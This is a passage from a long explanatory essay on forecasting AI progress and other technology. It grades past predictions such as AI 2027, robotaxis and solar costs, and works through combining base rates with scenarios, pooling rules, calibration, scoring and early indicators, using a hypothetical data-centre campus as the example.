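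Across all the numerical predictions, they put the pace at roughly 65%. That corresponds to a delay ratio of about 1.5 (1 divided by 0.65), which is, by coincidence, the ratio the forecaster first assumed for the campus. A scenario famous for predicting fast progress has run late by a fairly ordinary amount.

The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but reached only 74.5%. Non-numerical predictions were mostly on schedule, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the leader in the scenario was three to nine months ahead.

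The overall figure also depends on choices that the AI Futures Project had to make as its own grader:

- Giving all 15 numerical predictions equal weight would have raised the average to 75%. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the graders averaged the categories instead, which gave 58% to 66%.
- METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which contained an error.
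- The score for AI's contribution to research was very low. In a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, the team explained that the 17% came mostly from a change of mind about how much AI had been helping when the scenario began.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Progress may well have moved somewhat closer to the predicted pace, but the August grading also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was far off. Leaving out old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but it means that the 65% and the later figures do not measure quite the same thing.

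By then the scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technical ones. The chapter on mid-2026 described China merging its AI companies' efforts into one national project, which had not happened. The team's biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the American public would worry about AI.

None of this shows that the team graded itself generously. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, put events only about a month behind the scenario, a more favorable result than the team's own. But forecasters who grade their own predictions choose the measures, weights and starting values, and their reputations depend on the result. Outside reviewers make choices too, so their checks are most useful when they add a new measurement.

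In November 2026, METR published its findings from 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

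The check also has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to protect confidential data. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

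Eli Lifland's view of his own record shows how provisional these grades are. In 2025 his model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for whatever the model had missed. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he and his co-authors expected an even more capable system that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Neither system existed in August or November, so he was comparing one forecast with another.

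The same problem affects grades for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks one of the essay's eight major predictions as wrong, two as open, two as too early to grade, and three as on track, which means those three have not come true yet.

### Driverless cars

The best-known forecasts of fast deployment are about driverless cars. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In April 2017 Waymo, which began as a Google project, invited families in Phoenix to ride in its cars with an employee at the wheel. It opened a service with no one at the wheel to the general public in October 2020. Brin's forecast was right if supervised rides count. Otherwise, it took about eight years instead of five, a delay ratio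 of 1.6.

Forecasts of large fleets were much less accurate. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors put over $10 billion into its robotaxi company, Cruise, and stopped funding the service in December 2024.

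Waymo's driverless service quadrupled in 18 months, from 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to a reported 400,000-plus in February 2026. Its fleet then had roughly 2,500 cars, still only 1/400 of the million Musk had forecast. The early forecasters badly underestimated the time between the first driverless ride and a large service, but anyone who concluded from their failures that driverless cars would always be five years away was also wrong.

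AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects other prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of the olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, which he gave as a reason to stop training them. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places.

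Another failure was Dario Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing over 80% of the code at Anthropic, the company he runs. It is fair to call the prediction a miss, as in the ledger, or slightly optimistic, as Todd would.

Five predictions picked because they attracted attention can't establish a failure rate, so a complete list is better. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the year-ahead forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These results are still hard to interpret, because the report grades its own forecasts and could have scored higher by making safer ones.

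### Thirty years ahead

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of experts had judged that fewer than half arrived in time. The share was about 80% for computers and communications and below half in every other field. Albright thought forecasters did better in computing because it had kept getting cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate, which gave them a trend to rely on.

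In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a much wider collection of technology forecasts. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those from expert judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at naming things that would eventually happen, while quantitative methods gave more accurate dates. The two forecasters could divide the work in the same way, since his scenario lists things that could happen and her record is about timing.

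The same study found that forecasts were as likely to predict a technology's arrival too late as too early. This is evidence against the views that technology always arrives later than forecast or that experts always underestimate its pace.

There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over ten years or more. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched for it in 2019 and found that most old forecasts were too vague to grade and came without probabilities. Judges who already know what happened then have to decide what the forecaster meant.

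### Slow on capability, fast on deployment?

People underestimated what AI would be able to do in the tournament, and overestimated how quickly robotaxis would change the physical world. There are clear exceptions to both tendencies.

On capability, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. On deployment, AI companies' revenue grew far faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Solar power is an even stronger exception because it is physical. Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast its cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

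| | Too slow | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Language-model test scores, olympiad gold | Computer chess, SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| Deployment and cost | AI company revenue, solar power | Robotaxis, green hydrogen, carbon capture from air |

These studies cover fewer independent cases than their number suggests. The Metaculus questions, the tournament, the expert panel and Todd's review all cover roughly the same few years, and mostly the same improvement in language models. Together they are perhaps one case of forecasters underestimating capability, or two if the gains from reasoning models count separately. There are about three cases on the other side, and two of them, hydrogen and carbon capture, depend on subsidies and cheap clean power. A rule with four or five examples and four exceptions deserves little weight.

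The summary also fails to separate the stage of the technology from who made the forecast. The well-known failed forecasts about driverless cars came from people selling rides or cars, while the forecasts of test scores that proved too slow came from people with nothing to sell. Todd found that, over the same 18 months, company leaders predicted faster AI progress than occurred and superforecasters predicted slower progress, which suggests that the source of a forecast matters at least as much as its subject. The source can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament's participants predicted far faster progress on hydrogen than occurred, even though they weren't selling it.

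### Levels and trends

Some of these errors are easier to understand if we distinguish two kinds of base rate. A base rate of levels describes where a quantity usually stands, and forecasters who use it expect the quantity to stay near there. A base rate of trends describes how quickly the quantity usually changes, so using it means expecting change to continue at that speed. Both are outside views, but the forecasts they give can differ as much as those from a base rate and a scenario.

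The International Energy Agency put carbon capture from the air at about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, and a forecast of no change for 2024 would have been exactly right. Solar power costs, however, had been falling by about 10% a year for decades, so a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate. Costs fell by 80% between 2010 and 2020. Continuing the earlier trend from 2010 would have predicted a 65% fall, while the average projected rate would have predicted only 23%.

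Forecasts based on trends can also be too slow. The three AI companies had a combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters assumed it would double or triple in a year, to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI progress also accelerated beyond its trend in late 2025. To estimate how often trends speed up, a forecaster would need to collect long trends, including those that stayed steady, and count how many accelerated.

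A trend is more trustworthy if it has lasted a long time and its cause is still at work. The trends in solar costs and computing power met both conditions. Carbon capture in 2022 had hardly any trend to extend, so forecasts of rapid growth took the inside view, relying on plans and promised subsidies.

The forecaster's base rate comes from the delay ratios of ten past campuses, which have a median of 1.4. Her colleague could reasonably ask whether the ratios have been falling, because if they have, that median is out of date. She can check by sorting the projects by date, but unfinished projects complicate the comparison. Suppose two developers each promised a campus in 24 months at the start of 2025. By the end of 2026, one has finished on time and the other is still building. Only the first has a delay ratio to record, so the newest projects in her list will look punctual even if nothing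 has improved. To tell whether delays are getting shorter, she needs to include the unfinished campuses as censored cases, whose final ratios are not yet known.

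## Combining the two forecasts into one

A lender or a customer needs one probability that the campus will open on time, but there are now two. The estimate based on past projects is 20%, and the colleague's is 80% if his conditions about the use of AI hold.

Forecasters usually combine a base rate with a scenario forecast in one of two ways. They can start from the base rate and adjust it for unusual features of the case, or they can take a weighted average of the two forecasts. Adjusting keeps the result close to the base rate but leaves the size of the adjustment to judgement, while averaging requires the forecaster to state and defend a weight.

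### Several outside views, then an adjustment

Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends combining several models, then adjusting the result for factors they leave out. To choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, he would combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever best predicts his enjoyment. If he then ate a fruit containing miraculin, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, he would lower his expectations of dinner, because all three sources are based on a normal sense of taste.

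For the campus, she would first look beyond the ten data centres. Suppose that 30% of large warehouses and 10% of gas plants opened on time (invented figures). If she gives the data centres 60% of the weight and the other two classes 20% each, the combined estimate is still 20%, but it no longer depends entirely on ten projects.

The adjustment is harder because nobody has confirmed that AI shortens a campus project, whereas anyone can confirm within minutes that miraculin works. She should therefore adjust by less than the full effect her colleague describes.

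Muehlhauser thinks an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases to learn from. His example is the speed of computer processors, which rose for decades and then stalled in 2004 for physical reasons. A researcher who checked the industry's technical roadmaps for him found that engineers had foreseen the main problem, current leaking from ever smaller transistors, and had dated it accurately. But they gave too little weight to its consequences. The researcher found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stall, and the engineers' speed projections in the 2001 to 2005 editions remained far too high.

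When a case has no precedent and its causes are poorly understood, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends thinking through the causes, but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. The economist Robin Hanson would rather rely on categories that have already proved useful on familiar problems, because new theories about unfamiliar problems are too easy to invent. Neither approach supports a scenario that dates events to the month.

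### What "outside view" has come to mean

Muehlhauser also wants people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is nearly always more than one. Some years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo went further and asked forecasters to stop using the term. It originally meant reference class forecasting, but by his account people had come to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. One model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things people called outside views and his list of inside views.

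Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people give looser methods the credit that only reference classes deserve. He also objects to the popular practice of averaging outside-view and inside-view estimates with weights chosen by intuition. The two forecasters are about to do something close to this, so they need a better reason than intuition for their weight.

One critic replied that statistical reasoning from similar cases deserves its standing, because people are often bad at reasoning about causes in politics and society and are tempted by detailed causal models that display their expertise. The critic's example was an argument that AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But prominent writers had already compared much weaker machines to insects in 1990 and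 1998. That is a reason to be suspicious of people's impressions of insect-level AI, though it doesn't refute the newer argument. When someone else pointed to a more careful comparison with bees, the critic agreed that the old cases counted for less against it.

The two sides are close. Kokotajlo likes reference classes and trends, and his critic accepts that details call for more precise words. A method's standing should depend on its own track record. Trend extrapolation beat the typical participant in the 2022 tournament, and reference classes have a reasonable record on construction budgets, but judging an idea by how strange it sounds has no comparable record.

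Yudkowsky suggests that someone is using only an analogy, not a reference class, if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. The campus belongs with the ten past projects if its builders and permit offices work roughly as theirs did, but it may not belong if AI produces the designs and processes the applications. Her 20% is therefore the right figure for the case where her colleague's conditions fail.

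### The campus at 35%

Suppose that the conditions have a 25% chance of holding. The campus's chance of opening on time is then

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The same sum equals 20% + 0.25 × (80% − 20%), which is a base rate adjusted upward by 15 points. Here, adjusting a base rate and averaging two models are the same calculation, and the 25% weight determines the size of the adjustment.

She can combine the two sets of ten durations in the same way, giving each of the colleague's durations a weight of 2.5% and each duration from the record a weight of 7.5%.

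| | Past projects alone | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open within 22 months | 10% | 25% |
| Open within 24 months | 20% | 35% |
| Median | 34 months | 29 months |
| Mean | 42 months | 37 months |
| 80th percentile | 48 months | 48 months |
| Longer than 48 months | 20% | 15% |

The scenario makes an early opening much more likely, but a lender planning for a bad outcome still faces almost the same risk of a very late one. Three of the ten past projects imply 48 months or more, and together they still have 22.5% of the combined weight. The 80th percentile therefore stays at 48 months, and would stay there until the scenario's weight reached one-third.

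*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, points out that a weighted average of distributions can keep fat tails and more than one peak. Reporting only the combined mean of 37 months, with a symmetrical range around it, would hide the possibility of long delays.

The calculation also treats the conditions as all or nothing. If engineers and contractors adopt AI but permit offices do not, 20% is probably too low. Suppose full adoption has a 25% chance, partial adoption 35% and little adoption 40%, and partial adoption gives the campus a 30% chance of being on time. The total rises to 38.5%. A comment under *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes a similar weakness in Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method. In practice it tends to do worse than cruder methods because it assumes that exactly one of the models is correct.

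### Probabilities or log-odds

Averaging probabilities, as in the campus calculation, is called linear pooling. The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The forecaster takes the weighted average of the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability.

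The two rules can give very different answers when one of the probabilities is extreme. Take probabilities of 90% and 2%, with weights of 25% and 75%. Averaging the probabilities gives 24%. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour and 49 to 1 against, and averaging their logarithms amounts to calculating

9^0.25 × (1/49)^0.75 ≈ 0.094

These are odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.5%.

How to combine the 90% and 2% forecasts depends on where they came from. Suppose an event has a 90% chance if AI systems take over AI research by 2030 and a 2% chance if they don't, and the takeover itself has a 25% chance. Because the two cases exclude each other, their contributions add. The takeover case contributes 22.5 percentage points and the other case contributes 1.5, for a combined probability of 24%. A combined forecast of 8.5% would therefore be too low.

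If two forecasters have each considered everything they know about an event, and one says 90% and the other 2%, the 2% may reflect knowledge that the first forecaster lacks. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the log-odds rule as averaging the experts' evidence, which makes sense in this situation. The rule also responds more to very low probabilities than averaging the probabilities does. With a quarter of the weight on the 90% forecast, the average of the probabilities is 24% and the log-odds average is 8.5%. If the 2% fell to 0.02%, the first would fall only to 22.5%, while the second would fall to 0.3%.

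That sensitivity is useful if the doubter has good reasons, and dangerous otherwise. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that a single unreliable forecaster can move the log-odds average as far as they like. It also shows that the rule can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts forecast which of three developers will finish first, and each gives a different developer 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds for one developer at a time gives each about a 32.5% chance, for a total of about 97%, although one of them has to win. Rescaling the numbers fixes the total, but a developer's chance then depends on whether anyone asked about its rivals.

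A reply to the post describes a simulation in which experts all watched the same process but stopped at different times. Log-odds did better because it gave more influence to extreme forecasts, which tended to come from the experts who had watched longest and knew the most.

Both rules always give an answer between the individual forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. If two experts start at 50% and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 25%, the combined evidence justifies 10%. Some forecasters therefore push an average further from 50%, which is called extremising.

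For the campus, averaging the log-odds of 80% and 20% with the same weights gives 33%, close to the 35% from linear pooling. Linear pooling is still the right method, because 80% is the probability if the conditions hold and 20% is the probability if they fail.

### Which rule has been more accurate

Researchers usually compare pooling rules by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that log-odds pooling, which averages the log-odds, has typically done better on real-world data than linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, log-odds pooling scored 0.130 and linear pooling 0.138 when every forecast counted equally. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved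 the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a bigger gain than switching from linear to log-odds pooling.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 methods on questions about world events and about whether published research findings would replicate. Most methods performed about equally well, with scores on one set of 155 questions ranging only from 0.09 to 0.10. The simple average was among the worst methods, averaging log-odds was mediocre on the replication questions, and an extremised average did best. But Hanea and colleagues tuned the amount of extremising to the same outcomes on which they scored it, which forecasters can't do before the outcomes are known.

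Linear pooling did better in tests on language models. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker forecasters could together match the best one in their group. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. With these weights, at least one pair succeeded in 11 groups using averaged probabilities (linear pooling) and in eight using averaged log-odds. With equal weights, at least one pair succeeded in eight groups under either method.

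A group had about 70 pairs on average, so finding one that succeeds is easy. Fitted weights succeeded for 28% of all pairs with probabilities and 7% with log-odds, compared with 6% and 5% for equal weights. The fitted weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that correcting the individual forecasts does not usually explain the improvement by itself.

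Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found that fitted weights did better than the mean, the median and the log-odds average when combining forecasts from 15 language models on 94 test questions. He attributes this to the models' partly independent errors, which cancel out in a good combination.

Neither rule consistently beats the other, and there is stronger evidence that good weights help. However, fitting weights takes many settled questions, and these two forecasters have none for campuses like this one. Substitutes for a track record are less convincing. Hanea and colleagues tried weighting people by quiz scores, by the range of reasons they gave and by how much they wrote, and could not say whether the weighting was worth the effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* warns that sophisticated methods often overfit, matching past data too closely to work on new questions.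 With so little data, a simple weighted average is the better choice, provided the weight is carefully argued.

### Where the 25% comes from

When a forecaster pools several people's opinions, the weight on each opinion measures how much she trusts that person. In the campus calculation, the weight is instead the probability that the colleague's conditions hold, so she can estimate it like any other probability.

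| Condition, by the end of 2027 | Chance, given the earlier conditions (invented) | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers sign designs that AI produced | 70% | 70% |
| Contractors schedule crews with AI | 80% | 56% |
| The utility processes applications with AI | 70% | 39% |
| Permit offices do the same | 65% | 25% |

The evidence for each row should be about the people who will work on this campus. If the utility has used AI on its last 20 grid studies, that is a good reason to raise the figure in the third row, but a new model's test scores are a weak one. Evidence that AI shortens such work should affect the 80% instead, because the conditions require only that people use AI.

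Track records also affect how to use the 80%. If only 60% of the events to which the colleague gave 80% in the past happened, she could use 60% instead, which would give 30% for the campus. With the 50% that faster design and applications alone would justify, the combined forecast would be 27.5%.

Asking more people or AI systems helps a forecaster more when their opinions are independent. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven improved on the typical model's Brier score by less than 1%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what a forecast from a different model of similar skill would add.

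Suppose that five such systems give the colleague's conditions a 60% chance and an experienced permit officer gives them 20%. An equal average of the six is 53%, almost entirely because five of the forecasts come from similar systems. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes a combined forecast that avoids this by giving human experts as a group the same total weight as mathematical models as a group, however many of each there were. The same approach would give 40% here.

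No method will show that the weight is exactly 25%, so she should recalculate the forecast with others.

| Chance that the conditions hold | On time | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 31 months | 48 months |
| 25% | 35% | 29 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 50% | 25 months | 40 months |

Each extra ten points of weight on the more optimistic forecast adds six points to the chance of being on time. If a customer will reserve space on the campus only when that chance is at least 30%, the decision changes at a weight of about 17%. The two forecasters don't need to settle whether the weight should be 25% or 40%, because the customer would reserve space either way.

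She can test the base rate the same way. The ten projects were consistent with a true on-time share anywhere from 6% to 51%. With the scenario's weight fixed at 25%, that range moves the combined forecast from about 24% to 58%. This is wider than the range in the table, so she may learn more from finding another 20 finished campuses than from refining her view of AI.

### Ways to spoil the combination

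She could easily count one argument twice. Suppose she raises her base rate from 20% to 30% because AI is improving, and then also gives the scenario its 25% weight. She gets 42.5%, which is 7.5 points higher than if she had left the base rate at 20%, because she has counted AI progress twice. She can also double-count reasons for caution. The colleague's ten durations already allow for late transformers, so she shouldn't also lower his scenario's weight for the same reason.

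Several sources can also share one argument. Three articles that predict faster permits may all rely on a single company announcement, and together they deserve little more weight than the announcement itself.

Averaging the two forecasters' original dates gives 1 May 2029, which doesn't show how likely the campus is to meet its deadline. Averaging is worse for AI dates, because they often concern different events. Kokotajlo's 2027 is for an intelligence explosion and the expert panel's 2050 is for agreement that AGI exists, so the midpoint, late 2038, is not a forecast of either event.

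A forecaster can also pick the weight that gives the answer she wants. A developer who needs to show even odds of opening on time can work backwards to a weight of 50%, a rival can choose 5% and get 23%, and both can find respectable reasons afterwards. Writing down the weight and the reasons for it before doing the calculation helps prevent this, as does having someone with no stake in the campus estimate the four conditions separately. If the forecaster changes the weight after seeing the result, she should be able to name the fact about engineers, contractors, utilities or permit offices that changed her mind.

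## Setting confidence and updating it as evidence arrives

The combined forecast is a 35% chance that the campus will open on time. Whether or not it does, the outcome can't show that 35% was right. But the forecaster can check how well her earlier probabilities matched events and decide in advance how news about this campus would change her forecast.

### Calibration when some cases are still open

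A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will. If she gives 40 events a 35% chance each, about 14 should happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives every campus a 20% chance of opening on time will be well calibrated if a fifth of them do, but can't tell a customer which ones will.

Forecasters usually check date forecasts by their coverage, the share of ranges that contained the actual date. The combined forecast implies an 80% range of about 19 to 62 months, or August 2028 to March 2032. About four in five such ranges should contain the actual date.

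Coverage is misleading while some projects are unfinished. Suppose developers announce ten campuses on the same day, and they take exactly as long to finish as the ten in her record. Her 80% range for each is 24 to 63 months, and an optimist's is 14 to 30 months.

| Time since the announcement | Campuses finished | Her ranges that were right | The optimist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
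| 48 months | 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 96 months | 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

After two years the optimist has a perfect score, because only the fastest campuses have finished. A fairer test then is whether each campus opened within 24 months, because the result is known for all ten. The eight unfinished ones count as "no". A range can also be marked wrong once its upper end has passed, even if the campus hasn't opened. Six campuses are still unfinished after month 30, so the optimist has already missed on all six.

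Nobody can check forecasts of AGI in this way yet, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, which found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. In one experiment they describe, from 2021 to 2023, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated about AI test scores by the second year, although superforecasters kept underestimating the scores. But they warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may not be on long-term, vague ones.

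Past accuracy is probably a better reason to trust a forecaster than confidence or credentials. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. More confident forecasters were less accurate, and expertise in a project's field did not help, but people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others. These were forecasts of experimental results, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of dates.

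### What one result can show

Besides the Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome), forecasters often use the logarithmic score. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.

| Forecast | Brier score if on time | Brier score if late | Log score if on time | Log score if late |
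|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

(The colleague's 80% applies only if his conditions hold, so the two forecasters should really score it only in that case. The table treats it as an ordinary forecast.)

For any one campus, the 35% forecast scores second best whether or not the campus opens on time. Over many campuses, it would score best if 35% of them opened on time, with an average Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the 20% forecast and 0.43 for the 80% forecast. It would also have the best log score. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

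Luck can easily hide a gap as small as the one between 0.23 and 0.25. If the true chance of being on time is 35%, a single campus will be late 65% of the time, and the 20% forecast will then score better. The 20% forecast would also beat the correct one 26% of the time over ten independent campuses, and about 6% of the time over a hundred.

The log score penalizes forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning an olympiad gold medal, which later happened, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84, which look about equally bad, but their log scores would be 3.8 and 2.5. A forecast of 0% would have a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score, so one such forecast would make a forecaster's average log score infinite.

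A forecasting record is weaker evidence than it looks when the outcomes are related. Suppose the colleague gives ten campuses an 80% chance each of finishing on time, and all ten are late because one factory couldn't deliver transformers. Because the delays share a cause, they count as close to one miss. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten being late would be about one in ten million, and the result would be strong evidence against his method.

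### An indicator for month 12

The two forecasters can learn something before 2029 by agreeing on an early indicator, an observation named in advance that is more likely under one forecast than the other. Their indicator is that the developer has a signed power agreement and generators on site by 1 January 2028 (month 12). They assume a 70% chance of this if the colleague's scenario holds and a 20% chance if precedent holds.

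The scenario has a weight of 25%, so the chance that it holds and the indicator appears is 0.25 × 70%, or 17.5%. The chance that precedent holds and the indicator appears anyway is 0.75 × 20%, or 15%. If she sees both the agreement and the generators, the scenario's new weight is

17.5 / (17.5 + 15) = 54%

Power on site also makes an on-time opening more likely, whichever forecast is right. Suppose the campus then has a 90% chance of opening on time under the scenario and a 50% chance under precedent.

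| | Indicator seen | Indicator not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| New weight on the scenario | 54% | 11% |
| On time under the scenario | 90% | 57% |
| On time under precedent | 50% | 12.5% |
| New forecast | 72% | 17% |

She can't choose the 57% and the 12.5% freely. The scenario started with an 80% chance of an on-time opening, so if 70% of its cases now have a 90% chance, the other 30% must have 57% to keep the average at 80%. The 12.5% follows from the original 20% in the same way.

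The two new forecasts, before rounding, average back to the starting one:

0.325 × 71.5% + 0.675 × 17.4% = 35%

A forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make later. If she expects the news, on average, to raise her forecast, she has made a mistake somewhere and should raise it now.

Less than half of the jump from 35% to 72% comes from trusting the scenario more. With the new weight and the old chances of 80% and 20%, the forecast would rise only to 52%. The remaining 20 points come from the power supply, which would help the campus whether or not anyone on the project used AI.

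The colleague's conditions also fall due at the end of 2027, so in principle she could check them directly and disregard their weight. With power on site, her forecast would then be 90% or 50%, depending on whether the conditions were met. In practice, she may be unable to check them because a utility may not disclose how it processes applications. On-site power is easier to verify because anyone can photograph a generator.

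An impressive new AI model would be a much weaker indicator. If its release has a 90% chance under the scenario and 80% under precedent, seeing it raises the scenario's weight only from 25% to 27% and the forecast to about 36%.

The indicator needs wording as exact as the campus question, including how many megawatts of generators count. A campus with a signed agreement but no generators would fail it, but 17% is probably too low for such a campus, because that figure also covers campuses with neither. Separate indicators for the agreement and the generators would be more work but would handle this case better.

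Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They say that people dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They still want concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Reassessment leaves room to explain away an inconvenient result. Writing down the 72% and the 17% beforehand reduces that room without committing anyone to a particular response.

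### Making a disagreement specific

Suppose the colleague thinks his conditions have a 60% chance, not 25%. His forecast is then 56%, which is 21 points above hers. They have discussed the disagreement, and neither has changed their estimate.

Their next step is to find the crux, a question whose answer would change at least one of their forecasts. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about podcast debates on AI risk, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The two forecasters have already agreed on what "operating" means, and they accept each other's 80% and 20%, so they don't disagree about definitions or about how AI would affect the schedule. Their remaining disagreement is about a factual question, whether engineers, contractors, the utility and the permit offices will be using AI by the end of 2027.

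They then write conditional questions about the chance of an on-time opening, one for if the indicator appears and one for if it doesn't. If both accept the chances in the table, he will move to 84% if it appears and 28% if it doesn't, while she will move to 72% or 17%. Their disagreement will shrink from 21 points to 12 or 11. If they disagree about what the generators would mean, it may shrink less or even grow, so it is worth comparing conditional forecasts before the news arrives.

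They should register all of these numbers with a date and someone to judge the outcome. They could also bet. For $45, she could sell him a contract that pays $100 if the campus opens on time. Both would expect to profit, since he thinks it is worth $56 and she thinks it is worth $35. Bets work badly for distant or catastrophic events because the winner may never be able to collect.

Good conditional questions are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it happened.

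McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should be expected to change someone's forecast. A question about an event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low. The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Even so, the best question in the set was only about 6% as informative as learning the final answer. The sample was tiny, and the measure relies on what people say they would believe. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted.

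### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

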